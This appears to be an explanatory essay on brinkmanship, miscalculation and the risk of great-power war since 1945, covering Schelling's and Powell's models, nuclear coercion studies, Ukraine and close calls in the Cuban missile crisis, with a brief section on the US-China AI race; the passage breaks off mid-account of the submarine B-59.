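# Brinkmanship, miscalculation and the risk of great-power war since 1945, and whether technology races change it

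## Great powers, war and nuclear deterrence since 1945

A great-power war is a war with at least one of the world's strongest states on each side. The two world wars are the deadliest examples. No war on that scale has broken out since 1945, although the strongest states have built nuclear weapons and confronted each other many times. Historians and political scientists disagree about why, and about whether eight decades are long enough to show that the danger has fallen. Much of the argument concerns two ways that rivals who do not want a war may still get one. The first is brinkmanship, in which a government deliberately raises the risk of a shared disaster to pressure its rival. The second is miscalculation, in which a government makes a deliberate choice based on a wrong estimate of its rival's strength, resolve or response. Competition between the United States and China over artificial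 intelligence has added the newer question of whether a technology race makes such a war more likely.

### What counts as a great power, a war and a crisis

Great powers are the few states in any period with the strongest militaries and worldwide interests. No official list exists, but much of the statistical work on war uses the one from the Correlates of War project. The political scientist J. David Singer and the historian Melvin Small began the project, whose war data go back to 1816. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) reproduces the list under the heading "major powers". Since 1945 the list has included the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union (later Russia). China joined in 1950, and Germany and Japan returned in 1991.

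Whether great powers have fought each other since 1945 depends on when China became one. In the Korean War of 1950–1953, Chinese troops fought American, British and French troops. Singer doubted whether China had become a great power before the war. World Politics Review (2025) reported that no two great powers had fought each other in eighty years, which is true only if China was not yet a great power in 1950.

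The Correlates of War project defines an interstate war as sustained fighting between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths, under rules that Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War*. Organized forces must fight on both sides, so a massacre of prisoners does not qualify. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 soldiers or sends at least 1,000 into active combat. The project measures a war's severity by military deaths alone, so its count for a nuclear attack on cities would leave out civilians, who would be most of the dead.

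The threshold of 1,000 is a convention, and other scholars have tried a lower one. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, describes a dataset he built with Allan Stam and Michael Horowitz using a threshold of 500 battle deaths. It includes several wars since 1945 that the Correlates of War data omit, among them fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s. It also lists the Soviet Union as a participant in the Korean War. On that coding, the two Cold War superpowers fought on opposite sides of a limited war.

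Most confrontations between states stop well short of any such threshold. The International Crisis Behavior Project, which has collected data on them since 1975, defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a raised probability of military hostilities. The linked crises of several states make up one international crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, combines those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, added a lower category, the near crisis, in which leaders perceive a threat and limited time but no raised probability of fighting. They classify the U-2 incident of 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, as a near crisis. Because these definitions depend on what leaders perceive,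 the data omit false alarms that never reach a head of government, however dangerous they were.

### The record since 1945 and the "long peace"

From the late 1940s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union fought the Cold War largely through proxy wars, in which a rival arms or pays one side instead of fighting openly itself. There were such wars in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, though American troops did much of the fighting in Vietnam, as Soviet troops did in Afghanistan. The superpowers confronted each other directly over Berlin and, in October 1962, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Forces of nuclear-armed states have sometimes killed each other. Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their river border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. India and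 Pakistan fought again for several days in May 2025, when Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Russia has been at war since 2022 with Ukraine, which the United States and its allies have armed, but neither this war nor the earlier conflicts have grown into a third world war.

The period since 1945 is usually called the long peace, a name the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave it in a 1986 article. International Policy Digest quotes the article's central claim that the Cold War had produced "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" in the twentieth century. The period has since doubled. The political scientist Graham Allison told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) that the eightieth anniversary of Japan's surrender would mark the longest peace in modern history.

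The term "long peace" is most useful in a narrow sense, for the absence since 1945 of war between great powers on the scale of the world wars. *Wars since 1945. An Introduction* points out that the Cold War was anything but cold for Koreans, Vietnamese, Afghans, Angolans and many others, and defends the usual labels only on the ground that the expected Third World War has not taken place. The Korean War fits within a long peace defined this way, but if peace means the absence of any great-power war, Korea ended it, at least for those who count China as a great power. Siverson and Ward measure the Cold War peace from the Berlin crisis of 1947 to the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, but start it in 1953 if the Korean War counts, which makes the peace shorter and therefore less surprising.

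Gaddis also complained of a "curious bias" among students of international politics, who study the wars that happened and neglect those that did not. It is hard to establish why a war did not happen, since there is no start date or casualty list to work from. Nuclear weapons are the best-known explanation for the long peace, though scholars have proposed many others.

### Nuclear deterrence and its credibility problem

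Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. Nuclear weapons make the threatened harm enormous, but whether the threat works depends on whether the opponent could destroy the weapons first. A first strike aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive such an attack to destroy the attacker in return. Submarines are the clearest example of such forces, since an enemy cannot target them if it cannot find them. Missiles on mobile launchers or in hardened underground silos are also meant to survive a first strike.

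When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction. The term describes a situation, not necessarily a policy, because two governments can remain in it even if both dislike it and spend heavily to escape it.

Mutual assured destruction gives each side a strong reason not to attack the other's homeland. A country that has lost its cities has little left to protect by holding back, so an attacker must take the possibility of retaliation seriously. Even a modest chance of retaliation is a terrible risk to take for whatever the attack might gain.

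Threats over smaller stakes are much harder to believe. During the Cold War, West Berlin was an enclave inside communist East Germany, and Western troops there could not have held it against the Soviet army. The United States had promised to defend the city and backed that promise with its nuclear arsenal. Suppose, with invented figures, that Washington would count losing West Berlin as a loss of 10 and a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. Once Soviet troops have taken the city, Washington will accept the loss of 10 rather than launch its missiles and lose 1,000. Soviet leaders can work this out in advance, so the threat of deliberate nuclear war should not deter them. Larger arsenals on both sides make the threat even harder to believe, because they increase the losses from a nuclear war without making West Berlin any more valuable to Washington.

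The economist Thomas Schelling addressed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Weiner (2023), who questions several core assumptions of deterrence, summarizes Schelling's view that the weapons are so destructive, and further escalation so likely to bring worse, that a threat to use them lacks credibility. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", a threat whose execution the threatener does not fully control. In the Berlin example, a government that would never choose a certain loss of 1,000 to save 10 might still accept a half-percent chance of that loss, which comes to 5 on average. It cannot credibly promise to start a nuclear war over the city, but it can credibly engage in brinkmanship, which means bargaining by taking steps, such as sending troops into the path of the other side's army, after which a war might start whether or not anyone wants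 it.

The Soviet Union could not credibly threaten to destroy itself for West Berlin either. Weighing the losses from nuclear war against the stakes therefore does not determine which side gives way, but it does explain why two governments that both regard nuclear war as the worst possible outcome might still compete in running a risk of it.

### How often, how likely and how bad

Claims that the world has become safer or more dangerous often conflate how likely a crisis is, how likely a crisis is to become a war, and how destructive that war would be, even though any of these can rise while another falls.

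The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, the broadest count of crises, lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year. That total includes crises among states of every size, so it is not a rate for great powers. It does show that crises are common enough to study statistically, which is hardly true of great-power wars.

Siverson and Ward report Singer's calculation of how often disputes with a major power on each side escalated to war. Before 1939, 14 percent did. From 1946 the share was close to zero, with Korea as the only exception. These figures suggest that great powers continued to have disputes after 1945 but became much less likely to go to war over them. *American Diplomacy's The New Cold War History (1998)* similarly describes a Cold War full of crises that never led to all-out war. However, if nuclear-armed governments start disputes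 more freely because they expect the other side to stop in time, the share of disputes that end in war will fall even if the number of wars does not.

The factors that lead to a crisis are not necessarily the ones that turn it into a war. Iakhnis and James compared near crises with full crises, and then crises with wars, and found at least some differences in the factors that mattered. They also cite work by Alex Braithwaite and Douglas Lemke on militarized disputes, which rejected the common expectation that democracy on both sides makes disputes less likely both to break out and to escalate. A policy that prevents crises may therefore do little to stop the remaining ones from escalating. Those that remain could even be more dangerous on average, if the policy prevents the ones that governments would have settled easily.

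The destructiveness of a war depends largely on what happens after it begins. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars (2025)* uses yearly data on civil and interstate wars since 1946 and finds that the largest became so large because their fighting grew more intense over time. A simple model with escalation reproduces the full range of war sizes, while models without it fail to produce wars as large as the real ones. This is good evidence about conventional war but weaker evidence about nuclear war between great powers, since the data contain no such war and a nuclear exchange could do most of its damage within hours.

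How often conflicts start and how deadly they are can also follow different trends. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller says that the rate at which states started conflicts fell at the end of the Cold War, but that the deadliness of war has shown no downward trend over two centuries.

A hypothetical case shows why the frequency of war should be considered separately from its death toll. Suppose two rivals have one serious crisis every ten years, and one in seven of these crises leads to war, so they fight about once in seventy years. If nuclear weapons make each crisis ten times less likely to end in war, they will fight about once in seven hundred years. That benefits anyone who lives through the peaceful centuries, but if the war kills a hundred times as many people, the average number of deaths per year rises tenfold. Eighty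 years of peace would be compatible with either rate of war.

### The AI race

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence before others do. Some competitors are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. In late 2026, American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are in front, with Chinese developers such as Moonshot behind them. Governments care about the outcome because they expect it to bring military and economic power. Perry World House treats the United States and China as the global leaders in AI and counts both, along with Russia, as the three nuclear "peers". The race has sped up while nuclear arms control has weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and it had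 never covered China.

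## How brinkmanship turns risk into bargaining power

A threat that leaves something to chance requires a danger that a government can create but cannot fully control. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where nobody can tell exactly how much worse the footing becomes with each step. A climber on this slope is roped to an adversary. Threatening to jump would be useless, because the adversary knows the jump would kill them both. Stepping further down the slope is more persuasive, because the climber might accidentally slip and drag along the adversary, who can end the danger by giving way.

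### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Brinkmanship relies on the risk that a false alarm, a misunderstanding or a local commander's decision will start a war that neither government wants, and neither government can rule this out. An ordinary bluff relies instead on the rival's uncertainty about what the threatener will choose.

To create such a danger, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending troops, widening a limited war or bringing in new weapons. Schelling wrote that it cannot simply announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. In his view, Western forces in Europe could not be counted on to stop a Soviet invasion, but they resembled a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war. He also thought that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded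 because it was risky.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain why a careful strategist makes a threat no larger than necessary. A large threat would carry no risk if it were certain to work, but threats can fail or be carried out by accident, and then the threatener suffers too. A government that threatens certain war must either fight or lose its credibility if the rival has already gone too far to stop. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war instead, it has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war after the same mistake.

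A small risk is even more useful in what Schelling called a "compellent" threat, which aims to make a rival undo something. A government making a deterrent threat can wait for the rival to move, but a compellent threat often works by starting the harm and letting the rival stop it. In Schelling's example, one person in a rowing boat wants the other to row. "Row, or I'll drown us both" is not believable, but rocking the boat so that it might capsize is. A government might likewise expose both sides to a 1 percent risk of disaster for each week that the rival refuses to comply. The weekly risk has to be low enough to give the rival time to comply, since even 1 percent a week adds up to nearly 10 percent over ten weeks.

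In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling also compared nuclear crises to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash, so the best move depends on what the other driver does. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the decision to the other, but if both do this at once, they crash. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models the Cuban missile crisis as a version of Chicken that unfolds over time. In brinkmanship, unlike in the simple game, the players can choose how much risk of a crash to run.

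Some scholars think this account gives chance too large a role. In a debate published by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott point out that an accident does not start a war by itself. If a pilot flies too close to a rival's aircraft and the two collide, the rival's leaders can retaliate, protest or do nothing. Someone still has to choose nuclear war, and they think the danger lies in how people choose when they are angry, panicked or humiliated, or when a subordinate has the power to launch. They conclude that crises are even less stable than the traditional theory implies. Schelling also listed panic among the causes of unwanted war and noted that a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. But their argument does show that a rival's fear of accidents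 depends on its beliefs about particular people.

### The largest risk a state will run

How far a state will go down the slope depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose winning a dispute is worth v, conceding is worth 0 and a nuclear disaster is worth −d. A state that runs a risk r of disaster, and wins if the disaster does not happen, can expect (1 − r)v − rd on average. That is better than conceding only if

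r < v/(v + d).

With v = 1 and d = 19, the limit is 1/20, or 5 percent. A rival that fears disaster equally but values winning at 3 has a limit of 3/22, or about 14 percent. The rival can push the risk to, say, 8 percent, which the first state will not accept. It has this advantage only because it cares more about the dispute. If disaster became ten times worse for both, their limits would fall to about 0.5 and 1.6 percent, and the rival would still accept roughly three times as much risk. Arsenals can therefore still give a state bargaining power even when each side can destroy the other.

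Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, uses a more general formula in which a state also loses something by submitting. If it gains w by winning, loses s by submitting and loses d in a disaster, the largest risk it will accept is R = (w + s)/(w + d), which Powell defines as its resolve. If the first state loses 1 by submitting instead of 0, its limit doubles from 5 to 10 percent. A leader who has publicly promised not to back down may therefore gain bargaining power, but also become more willing to risk disaster.

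Reducing the damage from a nuclear attack has a similar effect. If a missile defence cut the first state's expected loss from 19 to 9, its limit would again rise to 10 percent. Powell argues that an American missile defence would probably increase the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States unless it were extremely effective. Even if Washington judged its defences accurately, it would press harder in crises because it had less to fear from each one.

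### Why uncertainty makes the contest dangerous

If both governments knew these limits, there would be no crisis. The state with the 5 percent limit would see that it could not outlast a rival with a 14 percent limit, and would concede before running any risk. It would concede even if it knew only that the rival was more resolved, and not by how much. Brinkmanship therefore occurs only when the states are uncertain about each other's resolve, so that each can hope the other will back down first.

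Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The state willing to bear more risk wins, but both states run the risk that has built up by the time the loser quits, which gives them good reason to bid cautiously. In his example, a state would accept a risk of up to 10 percent for a certain victory, and each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's limit is 10 percent or less. That state runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because bidding higher would improve its chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The model therefore does not depend on reckless leaders, so evidence that leaders dislike taking risks does not refute it.

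The danger is greatest when it is unclear which state is more resolved. If a state first thinks its rival weak and then has growing reason to think it tough, the risk in a crisis rises at first, then falls once the state becomes sure it would lose. The Cold War seems to fit this pattern. Richard Betts, whom Powell quotes, observed that the early Cold War, before each side had learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba how far it could push, was more alarming than the later phase. Powell infers that the calm later decades are a poor guide to a confrontation with a new nuclear state, whose limits nobody has yet tested.

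Small risks also accumulate. If a crisis goes through ten steps, each with a 2 percent chance of disaster, the total risk is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Neither of the two states above would have accepted that much risk at the start, although each step is well within the limits of both. Once a step is over, its risk has passed, and leaders compare only the next 2 percent with the chance that the rival is about to give way. If each side keeps expecting the other to quit at the next step, both can go much further than they meant to.

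The states in Powell's model avoid this trap because they know how quickly the risk is growing and plan accordingly. Under similar assumptions, the economist Barry Nalebuff showed in 1986 that a crisis in which danger builds faster is no more likely to end in disaster, since both states quit sooner. Real leaders cannot adjust so precisely because they do not know how quickly the risk is growing. They also learn little about it from getting through a crisis safely, just as a person who survives one round of Russian roulette, Schelling noted, has not learned that the game is safe.

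### How conventional forces change the risk

These accounts give almost no role to the strength of each side's army. Powell returned to this gap in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In his model, a challenger that commits more conventional force improves its chance of winning the fight but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. The challenger commits less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. When additional force raises nuclear risk more sharply, intense fighting becomes less likely and low-level fighting more likely, a pattern known as the stability-instability paradox.

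A challenger might escape the trade-off if it could win something limited without alarming its rival too much. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent in a crisis, but only under certain conditions. One is that the challenger has a military option that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, questions the assumption that more force always means more nuclear risk. In his model, two nuclear-armed states dispute something that matters to both, though not enough for either to launch a nuclear strike deliberately. The defender chooses how heavily to arm, which determines p, its chance of winning a conventional war. Once a war begins, it can end in an unintended nuclear exchange, which happens at a rate of n per unit of time. It can also end with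 a conventional victory for one side, at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where α is a positive constant. The second rate is lowest when the sides are evenly matched, because such wars tend to drag on. The war as a whole therefore ends at the rate

h(p) = n + α/(p(1 − p)),

and the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is n/h(p).

Suppose n = 0.1 and α = 0.25. If the sides are evenly matched, p is 0.5 and h(p) is 1.1, so the chance of a nuclear exchange is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. If the defender is much stronger and p is 0.9, h(p) is about 2.88 and the chance falls to about 3.5 percent. The risk on any given day of fighting is the same in both wars, but the lopsided war is less likely to lead to a nuclear exchange because it lasts, on average, only about 38 percent as long.

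Nuclear risk can therefore reward fast and decisive force. It can also reward restraint, since a defender with only a 10 percent chance of winning runs the same 3.5 percent risk by fighting a war it will probably lose quickly. Schram finds that nuclear danger tends to push strong defenders towards more force and weak ones towards less. Powell's 2015 model predicts only restraint, a prediction that fits India and Pakistan's limited war of 1999 better than it fits some other cases.

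Schram's main case is Hungary in 1956, with the Soviet Union as the defender of the existing order and the West as the possible challenger. After revolutionaries brought a new government to power, Soviet leaders first considered negotiating, then sent in 30,000 troops, who crushed the uprising in about eight days. The United States had talked of "rolling back" Soviet influence in Eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders recognized that the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West. When Nikita Khrushchev's son later asked him why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that perhaps they "did not have time to do so."

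The remark supports the view that speed kept the West out. It is much weaker evidence that fear of nuclear war led Moscow to choose speed, since, as Schram concedes, a government has many reasons to end a revolution quickly. He sees a similar logic in India's decision to send at least 40,000 more soldiers and police to Kashmir in 2019, when it ended the region's autonomy. That motive is also an inference, because the deliberations of India's leaders are not public.

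The result also depends on keeping n fixed. A sudden, massive attack might cause more false alarms or hasty decisions by a rival, possibilities Schram leaves to future research. If the overwhelming attack in the example tripled n to 0.3, the chance of a nuclear exchange would rise to almost 10 percent, and decisive force would no longer be safer than an even fight. The challenger in his model also cannot build up its own forces in response.

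In the same model, nuclear danger can replace soldiers in some disputes but increases the need for them in others. Deterrence succeeds only if the defender is willing to fight and the challenger thinks war is not worth fighting. Nuclear danger makes war worse for both, so it discourages the challenger but also makes the defender less willing to fight. Suppose that α is again 0.25, and that each side loses 1 per unit of time while fighting and would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange. If the disputed territory is worth 10 to each side, raising n from 0.05 to 0.1 increases the chance of conventional victory that the defender needs from 58 to 77 percent, because with a lower chance it would not dare to fight. If the territory is worth 22, the same change reduces the required chance from 92 to 50 percent. Schram suggests that West Germany, which both sides valued highly, resembled the second case,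 while many Cold War disputes outside Europe were closer to the first.

### Whether nuclear threats win concessions

The models explain how nuclear risk could bring concessions, but researchers disagree about whether it does in practice. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up, and threatened force if it refused. Some episodes involved several states, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. Nuclear-armed challengers were no more successful than others, even when they had a nuclear advantage over the target.

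Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are of limited use for seizing things, since an attack could destroy the territory the challenger wants. The challenger would also suffer badly from the resulting sanctions and isolation. Its survival is rarely at stake, so the target has reason to doubt the threat. Despite having nuclear weapons, Britain did not persuade Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal peacefully in 1956, and China did not make Vietnam end its invasion of Cambodia in 1979.

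However, a 2013 study by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to prevail. This may be because a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war has a smaller d in the risk inequality and can accept more risk.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as a victory, which makes the effect of threats hard to measure. Kroenig used the International Crisis Behavior data, which were designed for studying crises in general. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an earlier analysis in which roughly 85 percent of its observations contained no coercive threat. The dataset lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. Some studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for coercion, even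 though Iraq rejected the American ultimatum and the coalition had to fight.

The threat data are also an imperfect test because they include many disputes in which nobody mentioned nuclear weapons, such as those over Bosnia in 1993 and 1994. An average across all of them could hide an effect in the few real contests of nuclear risk. Governments also choose when to make demands, so if nuclear weapons encourage them to demand more, their success rate could stay the same even though the weapons help. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the findings also conflict because there are several kinds of nuclear crisis and brinkmanship describes only one.

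Schelling's theory predicts that in a contest between two states that can destroy each other, the more resolved will win, whichever has more warheads. A finding that nuclear weapons bring no general advantage therefore does not contradict him. A greater difficulty for him is that, as Sechser and Fuhrmann also find, leaders often pass up chances to use their nuclear arsenals for pressure, even when holding back may mean political defeat. Brinkmanship may be a workable strategy that most leaders are too frightened to use.

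### Russia's threats over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a recent but incomplete test of brinkmanship. In 2023 the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, in the debate with Hymans and colleagues, described Russia's nuclear threats as a weak version of the threat that leaves something to chance. Moscow wanted to deter NATO from sending forces, but relied on veiled warnings. By Stein's account, it had not put its strategic nuclear forces on alert or taken tactical nuclear weapons out of storage, so it had given up no control over events.

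NATO stayed out of the fighting, but the warnings may not have been the reason. As the American government grew more certain that Russia would invade, President Joe Biden ruled out sending American forces because direct combat with Russia could lead to a third world war. Stein concludes that no explicit threat was necessary. That conclusion fits Schelling's remark that the threat of escalation can exist whether or not anyone realizes it. It also means that studies of spoken threats may miss much of the influence of nuclear risk.

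Russia had less success in limiting Western arms supplies. The United States sent a new kind of weapon, watched how Russia reacted and then decided whether to go further, an approach Stein calls "learning by doing". For instance, it supplied rocket launchers with rockets that could not reach Russian territory, and Russia did not escalate. American officials also signalled that they would answer a Russian tactical nuclear strike with severe conventional force, a threat that was easier to believe than one of nuclear retaliation.

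In the debate with Hymans and colleagues, Joshua Rovner doubts that threats of this kind achieve much anywhere. Leaders tend to overestimate how competent and united their adversaries are, so they find it hard to believe that a rival might lose control. A government that relies on chance also reveals that it is unwilling to make a clear threat. Acting like a madman gives the target no reason to give in, because a madman cannot be trusted to stop afterwards. Rovner suggests that such threats may produce neither concessions nor escalation.

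The first year of the war in Ukraine fits that view, but Stein warns against learning too much from it. Russia may have tolerated the rocket launchers because their range was limited, or because it wanted to avoid fighting NATO whatever the weapons were, and the outcome doesn't show which. Its restraint also came during a slow war of attrition. A sudden collapse at the front would make conceding far worse for Russian leaders, and in Powell's formula, the worse conceding is for a state, the greater the risk of nuclear war it will accept.

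## How a nuclear crisis can slip out of control

Models of brinkmanship assume that the chance of disaster grows as a crisis continues. In a real crisis, machines alone are unlikely to create that risk. As Schelling (1960) put it in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A faulty radar or a stray aircraft is dangerous because it may push someone, such as a president or a submarine captain, into a decision within minutes and on bad information.

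### Where the chance comes from

False warnings are most dangerous when striking first brings an advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government expects to lose 600 in a nuclear war that it starts and 1,000 in one that its rival starts, because a first strike would destroy many of the rival's missiles. If it waits, it loses 1,000 only if the attack is real. It therefore does better by striking once it puts the chance of a real attack above 600/1,000, or 60 percent. If the missiles on both sides can survive an attack, striking first reduces its losses only slightly. It might then lose 950 by starting the war, which raises the threshold to 95 percent. Schelling added that each government knows the other is making the same calculation, so one side's fear of attack increases the other's.

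He also distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Bombers on constant airborne patrol may crash more often than bombers on the ground, but a government with some of its bombers safely in the air does not have to act on an ambiguous warning. If a force has to launch within fifteen minutes, its leaders must choose between possibly starting a war by mistake and possibly losing the force. Pauly and McDermott point out that leaders who worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm may accept a warning system that produces more false alarms.

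The political scientist Scott Sagan traced many such dangers to the way military organizations work. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Katzenstein (2025) discusses in *The Missiles of 1962*, compared two theories. High reliability theory holds that careful design and discipline can keep hazardous technology under control. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that their parts affect each other in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Sagan found strong evidence for both theories but preferred the second because the organizations resisted learning from their mistakes.

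An incident on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, shows how events can slip out of control. A sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, taking it for an intruder, and raised a sabotage alarm across the region. At a base in Wisconsin, the bell for nuclear war rang by mistake. Pilots were already heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

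Safety measures can create new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear bombs caught fire and crashed seven miles from the American base at Thule, Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber had been keeping watch on the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a breakdown from an attack. If it had crashed into the radar, the sudden loss of contact would have looked like an attack.

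Subordinates may also act on their own. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force told Arthur Harris, who led its bombers, to concentrate on German oil and transport. Harris kept bombing cities, and in October only 6 percent of his bomb tonnage went to oil targets. Pauly and McDermott see a similar risk with nuclear weapons, especially when a government authorizes subordinates in advance to use them. This can allow retaliation even if an enemy kills the leaders or cuts their communications, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. An officer without that authority may still be physically able to fire a weapon that has no lock requiring a code from superiors.

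In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that an ordinary conventional campaign can threaten a rival's nuclear forces, even without an accident or disobedience. An air force usually begins by attacking radars, air defences and command posts, while a navy hunts submarines. The radars may also warn of a nuclear attack, the command posts may also control nuclear missiles, and some of the submarines may carry them. The country under attack sees its ability to retaliate shrinking and cannot tell whether the attacker intends this. It may disperse its weapons, delegate authority to local commanders, or fire some weapons before it loses them. This escalation is inadvertent because the attacker did not expect its rival to treat the bombing as a step towards nuclear war. Pauly and McDermott note that even Posen thought some leaders might ignore the damage to their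 nuclear forces. No great power has yet waged such a campaign against another nuclear-armed great power, so the strength of this pressure can only be inferred.

### Cuba, October 1962

Nearly all of these dangers appeared together in the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles to Cuba, where an American-sponsored invasion had failed the year before. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy revealed the deployment and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. More than 100,000 American troops gathered in Florida for a possible invasion. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. While the promise about Turkey was secret, it was easier to believe the popular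 version of the crisis, in which only Khrushchev backed down.

An invasion would probably have been the most dangerous step. American planners believed that 10,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, but there were about 40,000, and they had short-range battlefield nuclear weapons. American intelligence never detected the Soviet warheads, which were on the island from 4 October to 1 December, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

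Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned of the battlefield nuclear weapons only at a conference in Havana in 1992. He then put the chance that an invasion would have led to nuclear war at 99 percent, though he based this figure on no calculation. Katzenstein writes that the local Soviet commander controlled these weapons for several days. Other historians doubt that he had authority to use them, because Moscow drafted but never issued an order granting it, and told him during the crisis not to use nuclear weapons without permission. It is impossible to know whether he would have obeyed if American troops had been coming ashore.

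False warnings continued until the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962, when radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to explode near Tampa, Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The facility that normally told them about passing satellites was busy watching for a Soviet missile test. The American military had hurriedly turned radars south to cover Cuba, and Pauly and McDermott say this made such false alarms likely.

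### Two U-2 flights on one day

On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing its pilot. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without Moscow's permission. Kennedy and his advisers did not know this and took the attack for a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin. Their mistake fits a pattern the political scientist Robert Jervis described, in which leaders tend to overestimate a rival's unity even when they know how divided their own government can be.

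Kennedy and his advisers had agreed a few days earlier that if a Soviet missile shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the site that fired it. Such an attack would have killed Soviet soldiers and left Khrushchev to decide how to respond. Kennedy was still able to put it off to allow more time for a settlement, and Khrushchev, who had not wanted the plane shot down, accepted terms the next day.

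Another U-2 strayed over Siberia on the same day, on a mission to collect radioactive samples from Soviet nuclear tests. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of standard alert procedures, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Kennedy learned of the flight only after the plane had left Soviet airspace. Khrushchev complained to him the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

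Katzenstein writes that the Soviet fighters held their fire at the last moment, when the U-2 corrected its course. They may not have been able to shoot, since a U-2 normally flew higher than the fighters of the time could climb. A fight between the Soviet and American fighters was perhaps the greater danger, because an American pilot would have had to decide alone whether to use a nuclear weapon. The two groups never met, so nobody had to show restraint, and the incident is better evidence of poor control than of good judgement.

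### The submarine B-59

The most famous story of the crisis concerns B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine with one nuclear torpedo. In a popular version, which The National Interest retells in *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and one other officer could normally have approved a launch together. By chance, Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was on board and also had a say. He is supposed to have argued with Savitsky under water until the captain calmed down and agreed to surface.

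According to the National Security Archive's reconstruction (2022), the most dangerous moment came after the Soviet submarine B-59 had surfaced. American forces had been pursuing it for days and dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. In his 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov recalled temperatures of 50°C, and more than 60°C in some compartments, where sailors fainted. Communications with headquarters were unreliable, and the crews followed the crisis through fragments of American public radio.

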